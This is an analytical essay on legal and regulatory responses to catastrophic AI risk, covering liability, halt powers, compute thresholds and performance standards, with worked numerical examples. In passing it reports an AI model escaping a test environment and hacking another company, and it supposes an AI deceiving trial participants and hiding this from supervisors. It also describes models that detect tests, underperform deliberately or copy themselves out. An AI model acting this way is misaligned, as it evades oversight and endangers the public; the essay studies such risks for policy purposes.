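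In February 2026, a California court agreed to coordinate twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service in these cases. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the main legal questions they raise will reach appeals courts before the end of the decade. These questions include whether free-speech law protects a chatbot's output and whether AI companies can use Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

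A social media case gives victims some encouragement. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a child, finding enough evidence that platform design had caused harm regardless of what other people posted. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that Meta expects to win on appeal.

Even if courts ruled that models are products, product liability would not cover some of the largest risks, because it requires a sale or some other distribution. It would not apply if a thief stole an unreleased model and used it to kill people, or if a model caused harm while the developer was using it internally. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database. Negligence law covers all these situations, so Ramakrishnan would use product liability to supplement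 negligence, not replace it.

The third possibility is the strict liability that courts reserve for abnormally dangerous activities, such as using dynamite or keeping tigers. Weil argues that courts should apply it to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable, because few companies build such systems and the risks may be unusually large. But courts rarely recognize new abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually do not apply the rule to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their possession. Many courts also exclude activities in common use, and dangerous AI capabilities are spreading quickly.

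Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability would be bad policy. A model that can find weaknesses in software helps both attackers and defenders. Under strict liability, its developer pays for the attacks but does not collect most of the benefit to defenders, so it has a reason to remove the ability. Weil would correct this with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't help, because the developer would keep the money and still block the risky requests. A subsidy for providing particular abilities in particular circumstances could work, but it would require expertise that governments probably lack. The argument is strong for abilities that mostly help people, but weaker for abilities such as designing new pathogens, where society might prefer developers to be too cautious.

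### Why use tort law, and why not rely on it

Tort law uses what developers know about their own models, and it applied to AI before anyone had written rules for AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that companies may find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single regulator. Where safety rules exist, lawsuits strengthen them. A court will treat a breach of the rules as evidence of negligence, but compliance does not automatically protect developers, so they have a reason to do more than the rules require.

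Lawsuits also bring information to light. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan cites studies finding that reputational harm from a lawsuit deters companies more than having to pay damages, and evidence that private lawsuits have helped bring about car recalls. The information lawsuits reveal may matter more for AI than for older industries, because outsiders have few other ways to learn how a developer made its decisions.

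The case against relying on tort law starts with the gaps in the chain. Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law only a supporting role because of these gaps, but they think legislation could close some of them. For example, it could require developers to investigate and document risks, or make doing so count in their favour in court.

Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote that article, has since become more pessimistic about relying on courts. In a newspaper article in September 2024, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and said detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were appearing, and he now says regulation before harm occurs is urgently needed. His main reason is that society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models, but the threat of lawsuits discourages them from looking.

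Strict liability would only partly solve this problem. A victim would no longer have to prove carelessness, but would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, so the developer would still have a reason to avoid collecting evidence of harm. Proof that the developer knew of the danger could also lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer failed to look for harm, disclose it or hire independent evaluators. They could also make a company's directors personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that even these changes would be enough.

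In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts several other limits. He says that liability alone would leave safety research underfunded because the research also benefits rivals. Strong liability in one country could push developers to move elsewhere, and a foreign company with no assets in the victim's country may never pay. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, so liability would have little effect if a state took over the leading AI companies.

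### The result in the running example

In the running example, suppose that courts apply strict liability and that every victim sues and wins. Amounts are again in billions of dollars.

A lower-harm developer pays the full 100 after a disaster, so it chooses the ideal care level of 1. A higher-harm developer causes harm of 900 but can lose only its assets of 100, so it also chooses a care level of 1, although its ideal level is 5. Each then has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The social cost, which is care plus expected harm, is 1 + 2 = 3 for the lower-harm developer and 1 + 18 = 19 for the higher-harm one. Since five in eight developers are of the lower-harm kind, the average social cost is 9.

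Now suppose only one harm in four leads to payment. A disaster then costs either kind of developer 25 on average. The first dollar of care saves one dollar in expected damages, and every further dollar saves less, so neither developer spends anything.

| Share of harms that lead to payment | Care by lower-harm developers | Care by higher-harm developers | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 9 |
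| Half | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| A quarter | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| *Ideal care* | *1* | *5* | *6* |

Lawsuits achieve at most 7 of the possible saving of 10, and the whole shortfall comes from the higher-harm developers. When only a quarter of harms lead to payment, developers are no more careful than they would be with no regime, so the cost is the same, although victims still receive some compensation.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the company loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it pays nothing if it persuades a jury that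 it took reasonable care, and the safer release makes that more likely.

The running example partly supports this. A higher-harm developer that ignores the court's standard does best by spending 1 on care and facing expected damages of 2, a total of 3, so it will obey any standard that costs less than that. If courts required slightly less than 3 from higher-harm developers and 1 from the others, the average social cost would fall from 9 to about 6.4. But if courts required the ideal care of 5, higher-harm developers would find it cheaper to ignore the standard and would go back to spending 1. Courts would also need to know which kind of developer they were dealing with.

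### Making developers pay for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, first published in January 2024, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. His remedy is to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

Weil gives the example of a company that uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so he would award each of the 100 participants another $20 million in punitive damages.

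This award is large enough only if every such use of the system ends in a near miss. If one in ten does, a company deciding whether to use the system expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make it bear the whole risk, the award has to increase as near misses become rarer. If a catastrophe of harm H has probability P, and a near miss has probability N, each near miss should cost:

PH/N

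In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil says that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, he expects punitive damages to fail against the most extreme risks.

The correct award can easily exceed what a developer can pay. Suppose a developer with assets of $100 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. If the probability of a near miss is 10%, the correct award is $10 billion / 0.1 = $100 billion. Paying it would take all the developer's assets and leave nothing to compensate the victims of the near miss for their ordinary losses. If the probability of a near miss is 1%, the award rises to $1 trillion. The developer can pay only a tenth of that, so it bears only a tenth of the risk.

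The scheme could work well for less extreme harms. Suppose that, for the higher-harm developers in the running example, near misses are ten times as likely as disasters. The developer already expects to lose 100 in a disaster, which leaves 800 of the harm uncovered. An award of 80 for each near miss would make up the difference. The developer would then take the ideal care of 5, and the average social cost would fall to 6.

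That result assumes that precautions reduce near misses and disasters in the same proportion. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies might prevent near misses without doing much to prevent catastrophes. He would therefore base the award largely on how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. Courts would then have to estimate that effect as well as P, H and N.

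Trout raises four objections to the scheme. Weil has not answered him directly, but his reply to van der Merwe and colleagues addresses many of the same points.

Trout calls this use of punitive damages unprecedented. He thinks it may violate the constitutional right to due process and would require a change affecting all of tort law. Weil admits that courts dislike punitive awards many times larger than the victim's loss, and in his drug trial example the award is 200 times the loss. He replies that state courts can change their own rules, and that legislatures could also change them. A law limited to AI would leave the rest of tort law unchanged, but it could still be unconstitutional.

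The most serious of the four objections is that there may be no near misses to punish. Weil accepts this limit but sees no strong reason to expect such a case. If such a reason emerged, he would consider requiring approval before release, as the United States does for drugs. But he also says that a model that understood its situation might behave well until it had the chance to do something much worse.

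Trout expects courts to estimate the risk inconsistently and to leave out much of what experts know. Weil answers that any policy needs such an estimate, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after a failure. This answer is stronger against detailed regulation than against Trout's proposal to collect estimates from many experts, because a single jury hears only the experts that the two sides bring.

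Trout's remaining objection is that a rare and unpredictable award gives developers little guidance, so they may find it safer to spend on lawyers than on precautions. Weil would have legislatures set the liability rules in advance and require insurance, so that developers would face a cost as soon as they deployed a dangerous system. That would help, but Ramakrishnan's concern about hidden evidence applies here too. If recognising a near miss could cost a company billions, its staff would have a strong reason to describe the event as something else.

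### The position in late 2026

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. In October, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, have argued that existing liability law would be more effective. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it did not say what would happen if they failed to.

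The policy does not specify how such cases would succeed. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone responsible for what AI agents do. Both a model's developer and the business or person using it influence how it behaves, and courts have few precedents for dividing damages between them. A California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own, but it does not settle how the developer and the user should share the loss.

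The model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability and cancel any contract that makes someone else cover a frontier developer's liability. It would also ban forced arbitration and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let people sue AI developers much as they can sue the makers of defective products.

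States have begun to sue OpenAI. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, with claims including negligence and strict liability, according to *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (National Law Review, 2026). On October 14, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Such cases can go ahead even if no injured person can or will sue. But they concern harm to a chatbot's own users more than large accidents that harm strangers, where deterrence is weakest.

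The European Union proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims of AI to prove their cases, but later withdrew it. Tran treats the proposal as one of several signs that lawmakers recognised how hard it is for victims to obtain evidence about an AI system. The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive, partly in response to the same problem. Neither reform would deal with a developer that cannot pay.

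## Command-and-control rules

A command-and-control rule can restrain a developer that could never pay for a disaster, because officials enforce the rule before a disaster happens. These rules take four main forms. A ban forbids an activity altogether, and a licence requirement forbids it until officials approve. A required safeguard is a specific precaution that a developer must take. A halt power lets officials or a court stop a particular model once they see a danger in it.

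The European Union's AI Act bans some AI practices and requires safeguards. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites the Act's list of prohibited practices and its rule on the "statistical properties" of the data used to train certain AI tools. A further ban, on apps that make fake nude images of people, began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The data rule is one of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

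The main American examples are still bills. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently forbid AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy those systems (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act is a response to hacks by rogue AI agents and would require companies to be able to shut their models down.

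### Why a developer's assets matter less

To deter a violation, a fine only has to exceed what the developer saves by breaking the rule, whereas damages have to match the harm. Suppose a rule requires precautions that cost $3 billion and could help prevent a $900 billion disaster. The fine must be above $3 billion if inspectors catch every violation, or above $6 billion if they catch half. A developer with $100 billion could pay either fine, but not $900 billion in damages. It would be unable to pay a large enough fine only if inspectors caught 3% of violations or fewer.

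Fines in current proposals are often lower than this. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would fine developers up to $1 million a day for each breach of its reporting and auditing duties, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A breach lasting a year would cost at most $365 million. Defying an order to suspend a model would cost up to $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

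Lawmakers can also threaten penalties other than fines. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would impose up to 20 years in prison on individuals and a "corporate death penalty" on companies. An executive willing to risk the company on a dangerous model may be less willing to risk prison. These penalties don't reach developers in other countries, so the sponsors also want international agreements and export controls.

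### What a regulator has to know

Officials need different knowledge for each kind of rule. To ban something sensibly, they must be able to define it and know that its risks outweigh its benefits even with good precautions. To license a model, they must know what evidence of safety to accept, but they can make the developer produce it. They need to know more to require a safeguard, because they have to choose the precaution and judge its cost and how much it reduces the risk. They need the least general knowledge to halt a model, but they need good information about that model and may need it within hours.

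Coglianese and Crum doubt that regulators know enough to prescribe safeguards for AI. They give the example of a rule that forbids developers to use racial data. A model may still learn to discriminate by using postal codes, which correlate with race, and the rule may also prevent developers from checking for discrimination.

The superintelligence bill shows how hard it can be to define what to ban. Its sponsors' early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The version they introduced narrowed this to systems that exceed human abilities across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But the bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly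 accelerate AI research. As Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out, the sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. By their own description, the bill would outlaw models that companies already use.

Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. All command-and-control rules work this way, because they are meant to prevent harm. The bill's broad definition is a more serious problem. Reckless violations would also be crimes, so an engineer could risk prison without knowing whether a model has a forbidden trait. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The current bill uses that term once and does not define it.

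Regulators can learn some of what they need from developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and large developers would normally send officials a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Officials should learn a good deal about small failures from these reports and tests, but they will learn less about catastrophes. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) found no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths in the leading developers' recent incident reports, so officials would have to extrapolate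 from smaller incidents.

### The best single standard in the running example

In the running example, the regulator cannot tell the two kinds of developer apart, so it must require the same care from everyone. With amounts again in billions of dollars, the average disaster would cause harm of 400, so the best standard is √(0.04 × 400) − 1 = 3.

| Required care | Social cost, lower-harm developer | Social cost, higher-harm developer | Average social cost |
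|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 19 | 9 |
| **3** | **4** | **12** | **7** |
| 5 | 5.7 | 11 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 9 |
| *Ideal for each* | *3* | *11* | *6* |

With required care of 3, the average social cost is 7, compared with 9 when developers face only lawsuits and courts work perfectly. The standard makes lower-harm developers spend 3 when 1 would be ideal, so their social cost is 4, the same as if they took no care. Higher-harm developers can stop at 3 when they should spend 5, but the standard still reduces their social cost from 19 to 12, which more than offsets the lower-harm developers' excess spending.

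Adding tort liability to the standard does not change how much care developers take. Lawsuits alone would lead developers to spend only 1 on care, and once a developer is spending 3, another dollar of care would reduce its expected damages by only 25 cents. Both kinds of developer therefore do only what the rule requires, and the average stays at 7, though victims receive some compensation.

The regulator can improve on lawsuits without finding the best standard, because any requirement between 1 and 7 gives an average below 9. Enforcement could also cost up to $2 billion per developer before the advantage disappeared. But this holds only if the required precautions work. Requiring $3 billion of useless paperwork would add to the social cost without preventing any harm.

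A ban would eliminate the expected harm and the cost of care, but also the benefits of the developers' work. ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026) opposes the superintelligence bill because it would sacrifice such benefits, including faster medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. In the example, if the alternative is a standard of 3, banning every developer makes sense only if their work is worth less than 7 each to society on average. Banning only the higher-harm developers makes sense if their work is worth less than 12 each, but the regulator would first have to identify them.

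### Uniform rules, slow revision and too few staff

Coglianese and Crum object to fixed rules mainly because AI is too varied for them. A system that detects skin cancer differs from one that recommends films in its purpose, internal design and training data. A uniform standard depends on the products being similar and their problems having well-understood causes. Coglianese and Crum prefer imposing duties to manage risk, but they would keep fixed tests for narrow uses such as an AI-assisted car brake.

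This objection is much stronger against a rule for all AI than against one for frontier developers, who are few and build similar systems. Lawmakers can also vary the rules by size. The FRONTIER Act would add duties for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and more for those that have spent $10 billion, provided their revenues are also large enough. In the running example, treating all developers alike loses only 1 of the possible saving of 10, though it would lose more if they differed more.

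The objection that rules are revised too slowly is harder to answer. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers update their models almost weekly. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the first minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, and officials would then review those requirements at least once a year. A developer could release dozens of updates between reviews. Defenders can reply that some rules go out of date slowly. A duty to be able to shut a model down makes sense whatever the model's design, and a licensing authority can judge each new model on current evidence. But a list of approved training methods would probably be out of date before it took effect.

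Rules also need people to enforce them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on this point. The bill would create a new under secretary in the Commerce Department to write the rules and review incident reports. It would charge large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering developers. Registration is much less demanding than a licence, because a developer has to identify itself and its main owners but does not have to show that its models are safe. The penalty for operating without registering would be $10,000 a day, which is very little for a company that spends billions on AI.

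Defenders reply that frontier AI does not require a large inspectorate. Ball thinks the government can oversee a handful of companies without a massive increase in its capacity, and the bill would leave much of the checking to licensed private bodies. This addresses the worry about the number of inspectors better than the worry about their expertise. A few inspectors who understand a new training method may be more useful than many who don't, and developers can usually pay people with that knowledge far more than a government can.

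### Who can halt a model, and who writes the rules

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then its most advanced models. Anthropic shut off access for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30. The order worked almost immediately, and it did not depend on Anthropic's ability to pay damages. It was also imprecise, because Americans lost access even though the order was aimed at foreigners.

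At the time, the administration and Anthropic were already in court over a separate dispute. MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* explains that the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that President Trump had told federal agencies to cut ties with it. This does not show that the June order was retaliation, but when a government has broad powers to stop a model, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is using them because the model is dangerous or to punish the company.

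The FRONTIER Act would put procedural limits on such powers. The commerce secretary could suspend a model, including one the developer uses only internally, if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court.

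Anthropic's draft federal bill, which it circulated privately among members of Congress in autumn 2026, would set narrower conditions for halting a model. Baker Botts explains that a court could do so only to prevent a foreseeable disaster in the near future that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could request a court order, and only from a federal judge in Washington, D.C. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the department could not shut down a model on its own, even if it found an imminent risk.

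Involving a judge protects against political misuse but takes time, which could matter if a model were already copying itself to outside servers. For imminent risks, Anthropic (2026) suggested a compromise in its Advanced AI Framework of June, under which temporary restrictions would lapse unless a court upheld them. The wording of the trigger also affects whether a halt power covers a steady risk. In the running example, a developer that takes no care has a 4% chance of causing a disaster, but there may be no sign that one is near. A court might well find that this is not a near-term risk under Anthropic's draft. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so read literally it could cover a steady 4% chance. Either way, a halt power is better suited to an emergency that somebody has noticed than to an ongoing risk.

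Neither power would cover the initial decision about whether a model is safe enough to release. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the FRONTIER Act leaves this decision to developers, who have a strong incentive to release their models. Licensing would move the decision to the government.

Anthropic's draft bill also raises an obvious concern about capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the company would be subject to the bill it wrote, and that the draft sets a high bar for intervention. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had said states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for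 Law & AI considers the draft "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

But Bullock also calls it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers have done. The thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people resemble those in an existing California law, so Anthropic did not invent them for its own convenience. The company also knows things about frontier models that Congress does not, and lawmakers can use that knowledge without accepting the company's view of when the government should step in. Anthropic's June framework, for example, included options for blocking new models when a developer had not completed the required evaluations, even without proof that a catastrophe was close.

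Even without capture, a halt power can fail if the official who holds it doesn't want to restrain AI. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and not rein it in. An official who shares that view could leave all the powers in these bills unused.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

The computing power used to train a model, or compute, is easy to measure but only loosely tied to risk. Many rules for frontier AI nevertheless apply only to models above a compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, while Anthropic's framework and the EU's AI Act set it at 10²⁵. Developers can estimate how much compute a training run will need before it begins, so they can tell whether the rules will apply.

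Changes in training methods can quickly undermine a threshold. Ball gives the example of reasoning models, which developers make by giving an existing model extensive further training with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers. Many earlier thresholds would have missed these models, even though the models were plainly at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by counting the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. This also makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting one large run into several stages.

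Even if compute is counted accurately, better algorithms can let developers train equally capable models while staying below a fixed threshold. Ball estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400% a year. If that means a fivefold gain, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years with 4 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

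The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold, but only Congress could lower it. Officials would have to consider advances in algorithms, even though these usually point to a lower figure. One reason to allow increases is that, as compute gets cheaper, smaller companies with fairly ordinary models will cross a fixed threshold, and Ball warns that they may be unable to comply. Together, cheaper compute and better algorithms can leave a threshold that covers more and more harmless models while missing some dangerous ones. Raising it would exclude more of the harmless models but also miss more of the dangerous ones.

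Ball would regulate companies instead of models, so that the rules cover everything a frontier developer builds and how it operates. Company size is harder to disguise than the details of a training run, but coverage still depends on how the law defines size. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer is large only if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would not qualify, though the government could still suspend its models. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory, because it requires developers above the compute threshold to have either high revenue or high research spending, not both.

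The running example shows roughly how accurate a compute threshold has to be. Suppose developers above the threshold must meet a care level of 5, while those below it face only lawsuits, which always succeed. If the threshold separates higher-harm from lower-harm developers perfectly, the average social cost is 6, the lowest possible. If one in three higher-harm developers falls below it, the average is 7, no better than requiring a care level of 3 from everyone. If one in five lower-harm developers also ends up above it, the average is 7.3, which is worse than the uniform requirement.

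It is safer to keep a basic requirement for everyone and use compute only to decide who must do more. With required care of 3 below the threshold and 5 above it, the average is about 6.6 if the threshold is accurate and 6.75 if it misses one in three higher-harm developers.

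## Performance standards and private verification

A performance standard specifies a required result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish it from other rules by which stage of a company's work each one applies to. Rules that prescribe equipment or procedures apply to the company's actions, performance standards apply to the results of those actions for society, and management-based regulation applies to the planning beforehand. Management-based regulation requires a company to identify its hazards, decide how to control them and check that the controls work.

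Suppose a government wants to keep thieves from stealing an AI model. It could order the developer to store the model on computers with no internet connection, which would be a command-and-control rule. Under a performance standard, the developer might have to show that a team of expert hackers can't steal the model in a month of trying. Under management-based regulation, it would have to write a security plan, follow it and revise it when it finds weaknesses. A developer could have an impressive plan and still fail the hacking test, or pass the test without a plan.

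### What a standard needs

Performance standards appeal to economists mainly because they save money. One AI developer might find it cheapest to remove dangerous material from its training data, and another to screen users' requests. Each can also adopt a cheaper method it invents without waiting for officials to change the rule. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese cautions that these advantages remain largely theoretical because researchers know little about how such standards work in practice.

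Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, classifies performance standards by, among other things, how specific the required result is, how close it is to the regulator's real goal, how officials determine performance and who has to prove compliance. He warns that these standards can work badly when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor performance.

A performance standard for frontier AI requires someone independent of the developer to measure the result before any harm occurs. Nobody can measure a catastrophe in advance, and a clean record is weak evidence of safety, because a developer with a 4% chance of causing a disaster each year would more likely than not get through its first 16 years without one. Regulators therefore have to test the model and treat the test result as a proxy for the risk. This works only if the model behaves in use roughly as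 it does in the test, and if that behaviour is evidence of how likely a disaster is.

### Passing the test and missing the goal

Volkswagen is the best-known case of a company that passed a compliance test without achieving the standard's goal. The United States limited the nitrogen oxides that cars could emit, and officials checked compliance in a laboratory. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the software turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The company evaded the standard for seven years. Its cheating was discovered after outside researchers measured the cars' emissions in ordinary driving.

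The fraud worked because the test was predictable and differed from normal use. A stricter limit would have done little good, since the software could still have been used to cheat in the laboratory. It helped to measure the cars somewhere the software was not programmed to detect a test.

Companies can also defeat the purpose of a standard legally. Coglianese borrows the phrase "teaching to the test" for firms that meet the letter of a standard in whatever way suits them best. An AI developer could train its model to refuse the questions in an official test but still answer similar questions that are worded differently.

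Sometimes the standard itself is too narrow. American regulators once required medicine bottles that children could not open. Many adults struggled to open them too, so they left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open the bottles. Early tests for car air bags used dummies the size of an average man, and the air bags that passed endangered children and smaller adults. Similarly, an AI model might pass a test on cyberattacks by refusing all questions about software weaknesses, including those from people trying to fix them.

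### How well AI tests predict behaviour in use

Testing is harder for AI than for cars. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, give two reasons. People value AI systems partly for solving problems that people can't, which makes the systems' behaviour difficult to predict and check. The systems are also general, so engineers can't anticipate every use, let alone test it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that, despite a great deal of research, it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

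Researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that leading models can often tell a test from real use, and that some behave better when they detect a test. This resembles the Volkswagen case, but Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised the test. A model can learn the difference during training without its developer intending it, so punishing fraud would not solve the problem.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic and keep watching models after release, much as the researchers did when they tested the cars on the road. But a realistic test of a dangerous ability can be dangerous. The OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) attributes the breach to weakened safeguards and failed containment.

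Tests are still useful despite these problems, but failing one is better evidence of danger than passing is of safety. If a model helps a tester design a weapon, the regulator learns that it can. The regulator learns less if the model doesn't help, because another tester might have succeeded or the model might have deliberately underperformed. Even so, a performance standard allows a developer to release a model that passes.

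### The result in the running example

In the running example, the regulator can set a ceiling on expected harm, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would cause. The best single ceiling is $6 billion.

A lower-harm developer poses an expected harm of only 4 if it takes no care. It can therefore comply without spending anything, and its social cost is 4. A higher-harm developer starts at 36 and must spend 5 to get down to 6, because 36/(1 + 5) = 6. That happens to be its ideal care, so its social cost is 11. Since five in eight developers are of the lower-harm kind, the average social cost is:

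(5 × 4 + 3 × 11) / 8 = 6.625

This compares with 7 for the best uniform care requirement and 9 for lawsuits that always succeed. The standard does better because an accurate test of expected harm lets the regulator tell the two kinds of developer apart, which it could not do before. A limit on the probability of a disaster would not separate them, because every developer would have to spend 3 to keep that probability at or below 1%, and the average would again be 7.

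The example leaves out a benefit of the standard, which is that developers can look for cheaper precautions, because it measures care only by the amount spent. It also assumes a perfect test. If the test reveals only a third of the real risk, a higher-harm developer that takes no care appears to pose an expected harm of 12. It can reduce that figure to 6 by spending only 1, but its real expected harm is still 18.

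| Share of real risk the test reveals | Care by higher-harm developers | Their social cost | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 11 | 6.625 |
| Two thirds | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Half | 2 | 14 | 7.75 |
| A third | 1 | 19 | 9.625 |
| A sixth | 0 | 36 | 16 |

With a test that reveals a third of the risk, the average is 9.625, which is worse than with lawsuits alone. Higher-harm developers spend 1 under either regime, but lower-harm developers spend nothing under the standard, compared with 1 under lawsuits. If lawsuits that always succeed were still available alongside the standard, the average would be 9 with this poor test and 6, the lowest possible, with a perfect one.

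To beat the uniform care requirement, the test has to reveal more than two thirds of the risk. That is demanding for AI, where nobody knows what share of the risk current tests reveal. If the regulator knew that its test revealed exactly a third of the risk, it could lower the ceiling from 6 to 2, and the average would return to 6.625. The serious losses come from blind spots that the regulator doesn't know about. Lowering the ceiling also gives developers more reason to improve their test results without reducing the risk.

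### Duties to manage risk

Food regulators had a similar measurement problem in the 1990s. American inspectors checked meat by looking at carcasses and smelling them, which rarely reveals dangerous bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry companies to manage the hazard themselves. As Coglianese and Lazer describe the rules, a company must list what could go wrong at each stage of production and find the points at which it can control each hazard. It must set a limit for each point, decide how often to check it, plan what to do if the process goes outside the limit, and keep detailed records.

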